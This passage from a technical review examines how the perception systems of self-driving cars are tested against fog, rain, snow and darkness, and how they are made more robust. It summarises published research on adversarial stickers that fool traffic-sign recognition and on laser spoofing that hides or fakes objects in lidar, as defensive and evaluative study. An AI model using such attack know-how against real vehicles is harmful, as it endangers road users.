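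A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if 30% of its light gets through 40 metres of fog, an echo from that distance keeps only 9% of its clear-air strength. The droplets also reflect the pulse and produce false echoes. Simulating fog in lidar data therefore means deleting some points and adding false ones. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) simulates fog in camera and lidar data together, using software that estimates depth from a single image. Tests of sensor fusion need matching fog in both, because pairing a fogged image with a clear lidar scan would make the fused system look better than it is.

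### A relative robustness score

To compare models, researchers often divide the average score under *K* degraded conditions by the clean score:

R = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / (K × S_clean)

A model that loses no performance scores 1. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, applied this ratio to real bad weather instead of corruptions. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One detector, YOLO11m, had an average precision of 0.682 in clear conditions, 0.688 in fog, 0.517 in rain, 0.516 in snow and 0.317 at night. The scores in the four adverse conditions average 0.509, so R = 0.509/0.682 ≈ 0.75.

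| Detector | Clear score | Average of the four conditions | R | Drop in fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.75 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0.80 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.69 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Faster R-CNN has the best ratio, but YOLO11m scored higher in all four conditions. Faster R-CNN's ratio is better because its starting score was lower. A relative score is useful for studying how degradation affects a model, but anyone choosing a detector for a car should also look at the absolute scores and at each condition separately. An R of 0.75, for example, combines no loss in fog with a loss of more than half at night.

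Even the separate scores are averages over thresholds. At the threshold for which Mahin and colleagues report detection rates, YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in clear daylight and 36% at night. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, hardly changed, so the extra failures at night were people it missed.

Much of the average drop in night scores comes from a few dozen large vehicles. Mahin and colleagues gave four classes equal weight in the average, although the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. Scores fell by 73% to 91% for trucks and by 22% to 34% for cars.

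Their clear images also come from a different dataset than the bad-weather images, with different streets and cameras. This may explain why YOLO11m did slightly better in fog than in clear weather. A corruption test avoids this problem because only the corruption changes, but the weather is artificial.

### From ImageNet-C to driving

Most later tests are modelled on ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers. It applies 15 standard corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five severities. Because researchers all used the same list, they could compare results across papers. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces how others extended the idea, first to object detection and then to 3D perception. Robo3D covers lidar, and RoboBEV covers systems that merge several camera images into a view of the road from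 above. More recent benchmarks corrupt the input of end-to-end driving models and either score the resulting path or let the car keep driving in a simulator with degraded images.

Most corruption sets consist of single images, but *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) uses video. It applies 12 corruptions at five severities to ten clips, producing 600 degraded clips of 128 frames (about 4.3 seconds) each. The ten original clips come from two days of driving in Michigan with a camera behind the windscreen, and three show city streets at night. Some corruptions are specific to car cameras, such as glare and a lens partly covered by drops or dirt.

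DRIVE-C has no labelled boxes, so testers can't use it to measure a detection rate directly. They could compare a detector's output on a degraded clip with its output on the matching clean clip, frame by frame. This would reveal people whom the detector misses only in the fog, but not people it misses in both clips.

Aher also gives every clip a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1. Aher calculates this value from the type and severity of the corruption, so its steady fall as severity rises is not evidence that any detector gets worse. When a network estimated the value from the video, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the calculated values, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation.

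### A stop sign in simulated fog

Neither a ratio nor a health value says whether a car could still stop in time. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards agency NIST, built that question into the test. In a simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). Its stopping distance in metres is

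s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. With a one-second reaction on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), that comes to about 26 metres. The car passes if the average confidence of five detectors reaches 0.75 before that point and stays there.

The first set of runs combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 harsher ones. Many scenarios went well. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings. However, the lowest sun position was ten degrees below the horizon, so part of the "low sun" effect is due to darkness.

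Some failures occurred in clear weather. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, average confidence was practically zero at 26 metres and passed 0.75 only within about 14 metres. In another clear scene, the researchers changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast. Confidence was about 0.65 at 35 metres, 0.15 at 32 metres and 0.40 at the stopping distance, and it became consistently high only about eight metres from the sign. With dense fog and a low sun added, confidence in the altered sign at the stopping distance fell to 0.02.

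The pass mark is strict in that a single detector's miss can fail a run. If four detectors find the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the run fails, though a car using any of the first four would have seen the sign. The pass mark is lenient in rain, because Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road stopping distance even for heavy rain. Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres on wet asphalt with *f* = 0.25, so a car could pass some of the rainy runs and still slide past the sign.

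The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. At 10 miles per hour they detected it early, but their average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about ten metres before recovering. These two runs support the simulated results on obstruction but don't validate the simulated fog and rain, which the researchers call simplified. The simulator's images also lack motion blur. The detectors were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, so these distances don't indicate how a commercial system would perform.

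### Snow reorders the models

Fu and colleagues tested a newer kind of system. Vision-language-action models are end-to-end driving models built on large networks that handle both images and text. On 12,146 recorded scenes, Fu and colleagues scored the path that each model planned for the next four seconds, using an existing scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

The score is a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), multiplied by NC (avoiding collisions) and DAC (staying on the drivable area). Failing either NC or DAC can therefore bring the score to zero.

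They applied nine corruptions to the camera images and compared 11 models. These four show the range:

| | Clean | Noise | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 87.0 | 59.2 | 79.8 | 56.9 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 86.1 |
| Model pairs reversed, of 55 | – | 4 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
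| Rank correlation with clean order | – | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The bottom row gives Kendall's rank correlation between the models' ranking on clean images and their ranking on corrupted ones. This is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. The eleven models form 55 pairs. In snow, 38 pairs keep their order and 17 reverse, including ReCogDrive-2B and OneVL, so the correlation is (38 − 17)/55 = 0.38. A value of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means as many pairs reverse as keep their order, and −1 means the order is completely reversed.

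Noise and overexposure each reversed the order of only four pairs of models, so the clean score was still a good guide for choosing a model for those conditions. It was a poor guide for snow. Some reversals can result from small changes in score, because the five best earlier models lie within 0.83 points of one another on clean images. AutoVLA, however, lost more than 30 points in both fog and snow and fell from sixth place to last in each, a drop that could not be predicted from its clean score.

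A model's score can also fall only slightly because much of it does not depend on the camera. When Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey, their best model, DriveBase+, still scored 53.0. The model also receives the car's motion and a navigation command, and in many scenes continuing as before is good enough. In snow, DriveBase+ scores 86.0, which is 94% of its clean score of 91.3. Subtracting the grey-image score from both gives (86.0 − 53.0)/(91.3 − 53.0), or 86%.

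An early version of another model, NoRD, lost only 0.3 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, less than any other model in the comparison. When the images turned grey, it lost 18.6 points, while AutoVLA lost more than 43. NoRD seems to have been robust partly because it made little use of the camera.

### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

The snow that reversed 17 pairs was synthetic, and real snow may not have the same effect. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well synthetic corruptions represent real ones in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They scored many models that label every pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on, using both the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and real photographs of bad conditions. Then they checked whether the models that did well on one also did well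 on the other.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for road safety. A correlation of 0.35 means that models' scores in synthetic fog account for about 12% of the variation in their scores in real fog, and a frost overlay predicted scores in real fog better than the fog corruption did. The result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes images lighter.

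The high correlations compare absolute scores, and a strong model tends to do well on any images, so some of the 0.76 probably reflects general quality rather than robustness. Correlations also don't measure how much scores fall. The correlation could be perfect even if every model lost five points in synthetic snow and thirty in real snow.

Synthetic rain can lower a model's scores less than real rain does, so a model could pass a test with synthetic rain and still do badly in a downpour. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) compared several kinds of synthetic rain with real rain and found that two older methods left scores closer to those in clear weather. Drawing streaks over an image of a dry street also leaves out the reflections of headlights and signs on a wet road.

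*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London company Advai, used three AI models to judge the realism of artificial fog, rain, snow and darkness in 40 street scenes. The models accepted as realistic 26% of the images from the best conventional tool and 95% of those from the best AI image editor. They also rejected some genuine photographs, including 8% of those for snow, so the best editor's acceptance rate was close to the highest that could be expected in practice.

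Ruck and colleagues found fog the easiest condition to imitate, and even the conventional tools' fog convinced the judges more than 60% of the time. But Agnihotri and colleagues found that synthetic fog had one of the weakest links to real performance, while their synthetic snow looked wrong to a human observer but best predicted performance in real snow. The studies used different tools, so these results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that how realistic synthetic weather looks is separate from how accurately it reproduces the effect of real weather on a detector. Testers have to check that effect against real data.

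AI editors can also change the contents of a scene when they change its weather. The judges usually rejected images from two of the better editors for this reason, rather than because the weather looked false. If an editor removes a pedestrian but the label for her remains, the test wrongly counts a missed detection when the detector finds no one there. Conventional tools almost never change the contents of a scene.

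People make synthetic bad-weather data because real data remain scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* lists a test set of real fog with 101 images. If each image showed one pedestrian, a measured detection rate of 90% would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

### Sequences, averages and training to the test

A single-image benchmark gives the same score to a detector whose misses are scattered and one whose misses are consecutive. Suppose each finds a pedestrian in 90% of the frames of a 128-frame clip. Tracking will fill in the 13 misses if they are scattered. If they are consecutive, the car loses the pedestrian for 0.43 seconds at 30 frames a second and travels six metres at 50 km/h. Types of corruption also differ over time. Random noise changes from frame to frame, while dirt on a lens stays in place and can hide the same part of the road for the whole drive.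 Video datasets such as DRIVE-C allow testers to look for long gaps in detection, provided that they report the length of the gaps as well as the average detection rate.

The choice of corruptions can determine which model scores best. Fu and colleagues used five main corruptions: blur, darkening, motion blur, compression and noise. DriveBase+ leads Qwen-Drive on these, with an average of 90.8 against 88.6. On their additional set of fog, rain, snow and overexposure, Qwen-Drive leads with 89.5 against 88.9. Neither average reflects how often a car meets each condition on the road, where heavy compression may never occur and rain may fall every third day. Engineers could weight the conditions by how common they are in the operational design domain (ODD), but "severity 3" has no physical unit. Because visibility is measured in metres, a company can write a value such as 100 metres into an ODD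 and have the car check it.

Developers can also train a model on the corruptions used in the test. This is legitimate, and some of the improvement carries over to other conditions, but the test score then overstates the general improvement. DriveBase+ was trained on blurred and darkened images. Under those two corruptions, its score fell 72% less than that of ReCogDrive-8B, the best earlier model on clean images. Under motion blur, compression and noise, which it had not been trained on, its score fell 33% less. Under fog, rain, snow and overexposure, its score fell by an average of 2.36 points, compared with 2.53 for ReCogDrive-8B, which is only 7% less.

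## Deliberate attacks and test-track trials

Tests on altered recordings leave out the sensors, the tracking software and the brakes, so researchers have also experimented with real objects and cars. Some altered a traffic sign or aimed a laser at a lidar to cause an error. Others moved a dummy across a dark test track to see whether a production car would stop for it.

### Why a small, chosen change can fool a classifier

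A simple classifier might multiply each of the *n* numbers in an image by a weight, add the results and report a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose some weights are *w* and the rest are −*w*, and each number in the image rises or falls by a small amount *ε*.

If coin tosses decide the directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about

ε·w·√n

Someone who knows the weights can pick each direction so that every change pushes the total the same way. It then moves by

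ε·w·n

The chosen change is √n times as effective as a random change that looks equally faint, where n is the count of numbers in the image. For a colour image 100 pixels square, n is 30,000, so the chosen change moves the total about 173 times as far.

Real networks often behave roughly like simple sums when the changes to their input are small. An attacker doesn't need to know the network inside the car, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. A pattern designed against one sometimes works on another, which researchers call a transfer attack. On the road, attackers cannot adjust every pixel, so they usually change a small area a lot, for example with a sticker. The pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

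### The altered stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target network misclassified it as another sign of their choosing in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

That network was a classifier, which only labels the sign in an image. A car needs a detector, which must also locate the sign in a whole street scene. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that standard detectors still recognised the altered signs. But by 2018 Eykholt's team had patterns that also worked on detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

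### Published sign attacks on four production cars

An attack that fools one car is weak evidence that it would fool others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that display traffic signs to the driver. They reproduced three published attacks for hiding a sign from the software, including one by Eykholt's team, and designed each against two networks of their own, which gave six altered versions of each sign.

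The researchers drove each car past each version three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

| Car | Sign | Altered versions that worked | Car keeps signs in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
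| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, both in all three runs, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Laboratory success was a poor guide to which attack would work on a real vehicle. One of the two successful combinations used the method with the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, while the method with the highest, 89.8%, did not work on any car.

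The failures are not conclusive, because three failures in three runs cannot rule out a true attack success rate as high as 63% for that combination. The low speed also gave the software more time to detect the sign. Covering the last 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but about three seconds at 35 mph.

### Remembering a sign

Ordinary tracking software drops an object within a few seconds of no longer detecting it. Wang and colleagues tested sign memory in four cars. They placed a normal sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

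To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for a detection. To fake a sign, it has to work during only one. If there are *m* stretches and the attack works in each with independent probability *x*, the chances of success are

hiding: xᵐ

faking: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

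Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to new outdoor measurements of attacks designed with full knowledge of the target network. The method from Eykholt's team hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but by this calculation it would hide the sign from a car with memory in only 7% of approaches. The calculation treats the stretches of each approach as independent, which they are not, because the sticker and the network stay the same. But the attack worked in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres from the sign, so its chance of hiding the sign throughout an approach could hardly exceed 10%.

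However, memory does not fully explain the results in the car park. The car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, while two of the signs fooled a car with memory. The researchers didn't try faked signs on the cars, so the prediction that these would work better is still based only on calculation.

Jha argued in *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* that altered stop signs are unlikely to cause a hazard, because tracking over time and combining several sensors compensate for errors. Tracking does protect against hidden signs, but it makes faked signs worse because the car also retains false detections.

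### Laser interference with lidar

Lidar relies on returning laser light, so an attacker can interfere with it by sending laser light of their own. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also from NDSS 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did this from the side of a private test road as a car with a roof-mounted lidar approached at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood two metres from the lane.

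Without interference, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres. With interference and the car travelling at 60 km/h, it missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

Some newer lidars check whether a returning pulse is their own. A different form of interference hid the pedestrian from one of these lidars every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's signal. But even without interference, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range, so ordinary misses may explain the result as much as the attack does.

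Sato and colleagues also tested a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under interference it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another test, while travelling at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The vehicle had an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. They note that their equipment is costly and that robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

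Adding cameras to a lidar detector may protect it from lidar interference less than expected. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated such interference in recorded drives and tested nine detectors, one of which combined lidar with cameras. In the hardest test with phantom cars, that detector reported 37% of them as real, compared with 32% to 54% for the other eight. When the simulation removed all lidar points in a 20-degree sector around a real car, the combined detector missed the car every time. Zhang and colleagues have not yet confirmed these results with real interference. An attacker might also falsify the camera and lidar data together, but *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tested this only by altering recordings.

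Better sensors can recover part of the loss. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype lidar that also checks the strength of each returning pulse. Under attack, with a pedestrian at 40 metres, the check raised the share of correct measurements from zero to 73%. The researchers applied the check after collecting the data, so they have not yet shown it working live.

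### Braking for a dummy at night

The American motoring organisation AAA ran track trials without trying to deceive the cars. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), it drove four production cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing at walking pace. Each car made five runs per condition. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The driver released the accelerator when the car gave a warning but never touched the brake.

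| Collisions avoided | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

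In AAA's 2019 trial, earlier versions of the same models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, so avoiding 12 collisions in 20 is a large improvement. However, these counts don't measure how close the cars came to the dummy. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Camry stopped 1.4 to 2.1 metres short of it, while the Model 3 stopped only 26 to 46 centimetres short in its four successful runs.

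High-visibility clothing slightly improved the night total, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs with that clothing. With so few runs, that result could be due to chance. If clothing made no difference, both of the Accord's successes would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs about 22% of the time.

A separate trial makes chance a less likely explanation. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h), with a pedestrian dummy in four outfits under three levels of lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed in any lighting when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips resembled those on road workers' clothing, which help human drivers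 recognise a moving person. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V also slowed less in brighter light, losing 95% of its speed at 10 lux of street lighting but only 62% at 20 lux.

The CR-V had earned the second-highest grade in IIHS's regular night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, most cars with that grade in the first round of ratings had struggled on low beams. Streetsblog's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) reports that Honda called the clothing trial "non-standard". The trial is useful because it is non-standard, since a good grade in the regular test covers only that test's conditions.

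Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, has run into the same problem. Its representative Adriano Palao told Auto Express, in *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, that small variations have a "tremendous effect" on driver assistance and that some manufacturers had tuned their systems to the tests. The remedy is to vary the test scenarios, as Palao, Schram and colleagues describe in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. Under Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), laboratories check manufacturers' performance claims by introducing changes such as faster pedestrians, roadside clutter, obstructed views and glare.

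The AAA and IIHS results concern driver assistance and do not apply to robotaxis, which have more sensors. AAA also tested only on dry asphalt, so its figures do not show how the systems perform in rain.

### Attackers and ordinary darkness

An attack needs somebody with a motive, and often with skill, equipment and a good position. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, erasing an object from lidar data leads to a collision only if the interference is continuous, the object is close, and lidar dominates the fused estimate. Someone who wants to cause a crash has easier options, such as taking down a stop sign. However, anyone who finds a pattern that works can print many copies, and each may fool every car with the same software until the manufacturer fixes it.

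Darkness and reflective clothing can cause failures as repeatable as those caused by deliberate attacks. The two successful sign attacks worked in six runs out of six, and the Accord failed to respond to high-visibility clothing in five out of five. Road crews wear such clothing every night. IIHS has found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Ordinary night driving therefore looks like a larger present danger than attacks for the cars in these trials. Attacks matter more as rare events that could affect many vehicles at once.

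### Does resisting attacks help in fog?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection. In the simple classifier above, a total far from zero protects against both random noise and chosen changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that something similar holds for real networks, and that people who study attacks and people who study corruptions are working on essentially the same problem. In its experiments, training a network to resist attacks also helped with many corruptions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that making a network more resistant to one class of small chosen changes provably makes it more resistant to random noise.

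In the same 2019 experiments, however, training against attacks made networks significantly worse in fog and at altered contrast. This may be partly because such training usually covers tiny changes to each pixel, while fog can remove most of a distant pedestrian's contrast. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also points out that most common corruptions have no proper mathematical description, so researchers cannot search for the worst case among them as they do with attacks.

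*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measured how well classifiers handle naturally different sets of photographs, after adjusting for their accuracy on familiar ones. This robustness correlated mostly weakly with resistance to attacks and synthetic corruptions, with correlations ranging from −0.26 to 0.61. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) offers an explanation. Training against attacks can make a network rely more on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object, and these may be missing in new conditions.

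These studies used image classifiers rather than car detectors, and none measured real fog on a road. Still, they give much stronger support to the narrow claim that resistance to attacks predicts behaviour under pixel noise than to the broader claim that it also predicts behaviour under different weather conditions.

A detector's resistance to one attack may not predict its resistance to another. Among the nine lidar detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, those that coped best with removed objects tended to report the most phantom ones, and a detector's rank on one accounted for 87% of the variation in its rank on the other. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common training technique, in which developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to give the network more examples. A phantom car looks much like these pasted objects.

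## Experiments on making perception more robust

Attempts to make perception more robust often have side effects. For example, pasting objects into the training data may have caused the phantom cars. A method can also work well only against the kinds of damage its developers anticipated, so the most informative experiments include kinds that were left out of training.

### Fog and blur in the training data

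A network trained only on clear images may learn to recognise pedestrians partly by fine texture, which fog removes. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes that such networks can lose more than half their accuracy on degraded images. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images with their original labels, so that the network learns to rely more on features that remain after the alterations. Training takes longer, but the finished network runs just as fast.

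*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) added simulated fog to Waymo's public driving images for training and reports a detection rate about 15% above the baseline. The test images also contained simulated fog, so the gain in real fog could be smaller. Varying the fog density also seems to help. Mohamed and Huang, working with 270,000 Waymo images, found that training on a mixture of fog densities gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of training on a single density with a third more images. They recommend training first on simulated fog and then on the few real foggy images available.

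Augmentation with damaged images seems to help more against stronger damage of the same kind than against different kinds of damage. Among the driving models that Fu and colleagues tested, those trained this way also lost the least performance when blur and darkness exceeded the training levels. At the most severe levels, DriveBase+ led the other models by 4.3 to 5.4 points out of 100. Under severe motion blur, compression and noise, which its training had not included, it led by 2.8 to 3.4 points. The models differ in more than their training images, so augmentation may explain only part of these leads.

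The best training images for one kind of bad weather sometimes show another kind. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained detectors on clear photographs plus real photographs of one kind of bad weather. Training on photographs of a condition usually improved detection in that condition most, but detection in fog improved more after training on snow or rain than after training on fog. The pattern differed with simulated weather, where night and rain images helped most overall.

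### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training replaces random damage with the most harmful change that the engineers can find. For a network with weights *θ*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

*L* is the loss, which grows as the network's output *f* gets further from the correct label. The inner maximisation searches for the change *δ* that raises the loss most without altering any pixel value by more than *ε*. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Training repeats the two steps over the whole dataset.

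For the simple stop-sign classifier described earlier, the inner search has an exact answer. The worst change lowers the total by ε·w·n, so a stop sign is safe only if its total exceeds that amount. No such formula exists for a large network, so engineers approximate the worst change in many small steps. Taking 20 steps adds about 20 passes through the network for every image, so training takes about 21 times as much computation.

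According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), basic adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, still leaves only modest accuracy under attack, and protects mainly against the kinds of changes searched for during training. In *SABER* (2025), researchers put a camera-based detector through two rounds of retraining, with a tenth of its training data replaced by images altered by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. An adversarial object placed in the scene still fooled it. This was a mild defence, and a more thorough one might have done better, but an object that changes a small area a lot is a very different threat from a faint change to every pixel.

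Lidar detectors may also need adversarial training. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recent models clearly beat older ones on clean data but remain fragile when an attacker shifts the lidar points, even for objects close to the car. It recommends including adversarial examples in training as a direction for future models.

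The formula assumes a small change to each pixel, so it does not cover weather such as fog. *From Snow to Rain* compares methods that instead use a second network, a generative model trained on real degraded images, to add snow or rain to pictures of traffic signs. Training can use random samples of this weather or search for the version that the perception model handles worst. The search covers realistic changes that a limit on pixel values would exclude, but only those that the generator can produce, and it makes training take more computation.

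### Finding weak spots in recorded drives

A large fleet records far more data than people can label. MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, a reposted trade article from when Waymo had driven about ten million miles, quotes an estimate that labelling one hour of driving takes 800 hours of human work. If Waymo's cars now cover four million miles a week at an average of 20 miles per hour, labelling everything at that rate would take four million people working full time. Software now does much of the labelling, but engineers still have to choose which scenes get human attention.

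Hologram, a tool from Koopman's company Edge Case Research, looks for detections that barely succeed. It runs a detector on unlabelled footage, adds slight noise and runs the detector again. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian with a score of 0.95 will probably still be detected, while one with a score of 0.52 may drop to 0.45 and be missed. The tool marks near misses in orange and complete failures in red, and engineers can then look for a common cause, such as a stop sign close to a pole. They label similar scenes and add them to the training data.

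This saves much labelling, but it cannot reveal a person the detector misses in both runs. Not every fragile detection is dangerous, since the tracker may cover a brief loss. MfgRobots gives no figures for how many flagged scenes exposed a real weakness or how much retraining helped, and the main advocate it quotes co-founded the company that makes the tool. Retraining on these scenes may not work, as Waymo's difficulties with school buses suggest, and engineers must then retest everything the network could do before.

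### Training for a missing sensor

Combining sensors means that no single sensor has to work in every condition, but a network that always receives camera and lidar data together can come to depend on both. Sensor dropout counters this by hiding one sensor's data in some training examples. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to BEVFusion, a widely used network that merges camera and lidar data into a map of the scene from above. The network was trained on every example three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. The merged map is the plain average of the two sensors' maps, and if one sensor is missing, the network uses the other's map unchanged.

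| Average precision | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.011 | 0.564 |
| Essl and colleagues' version | 0.674 | 0.200 | 0.645 |
| UniBEV, a rival design | 0.642 | 0.350 | 0.582 |

Standard BEVFusion detects almost nothing without lidar, even though its cameras still work. Essl and colleagues' version recovers part of the lost performance. With both sensors working, its average precision is slightly higher than the standard network's, but it scores slightly lower (0.697 against 0.703) on a broader detection measure that also counts errors in position and speed. UniBEV does much better on cameras alone but loses some precision when both sensors work.

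Training a network to work with a missing sensor does not prepare it for a sensor that gives misleading data. On the broader score, the new version reached 0.357 in the most severe "camera fog", barely above the standard network's 0.345, but it scored 0.696 with no camera. If the lidar data in the fog test were clean, as the label implies, the new version would have scored much higher with the cameras switched off.

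Misaligned sensors can also cause perception errors. *MambaFusion* (2026) hides sensors at random with a probability of 15% during training and adds a component that learns to realign camera and lidar data. Rotating the cameras by one degree and shifting them by ten centimetres lowered the score by 5.3 points out of 100 without this component and by 3.2 points with it.

### Deciding which part of the view to trust

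A car that could tell how reliable each sensor was at each moment could give more weight to the more reliable ones. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates reliability for the whole scene and combines this with local evidence to decide whether to use cameras, lidar or both for each possible object. But often only part of a sensor's view is impaired. For example, mud may cover one corner of a lens while the rest of the image still shows a traffic light.

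Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, therefore estimate reliability cell by cell. Their software damages training data in 13 ways, such as glare, mud and missing lidar sectors, and records how badly it has damaged each cell on a scale *M* from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict an uncertainty *V* that grows with the damage:

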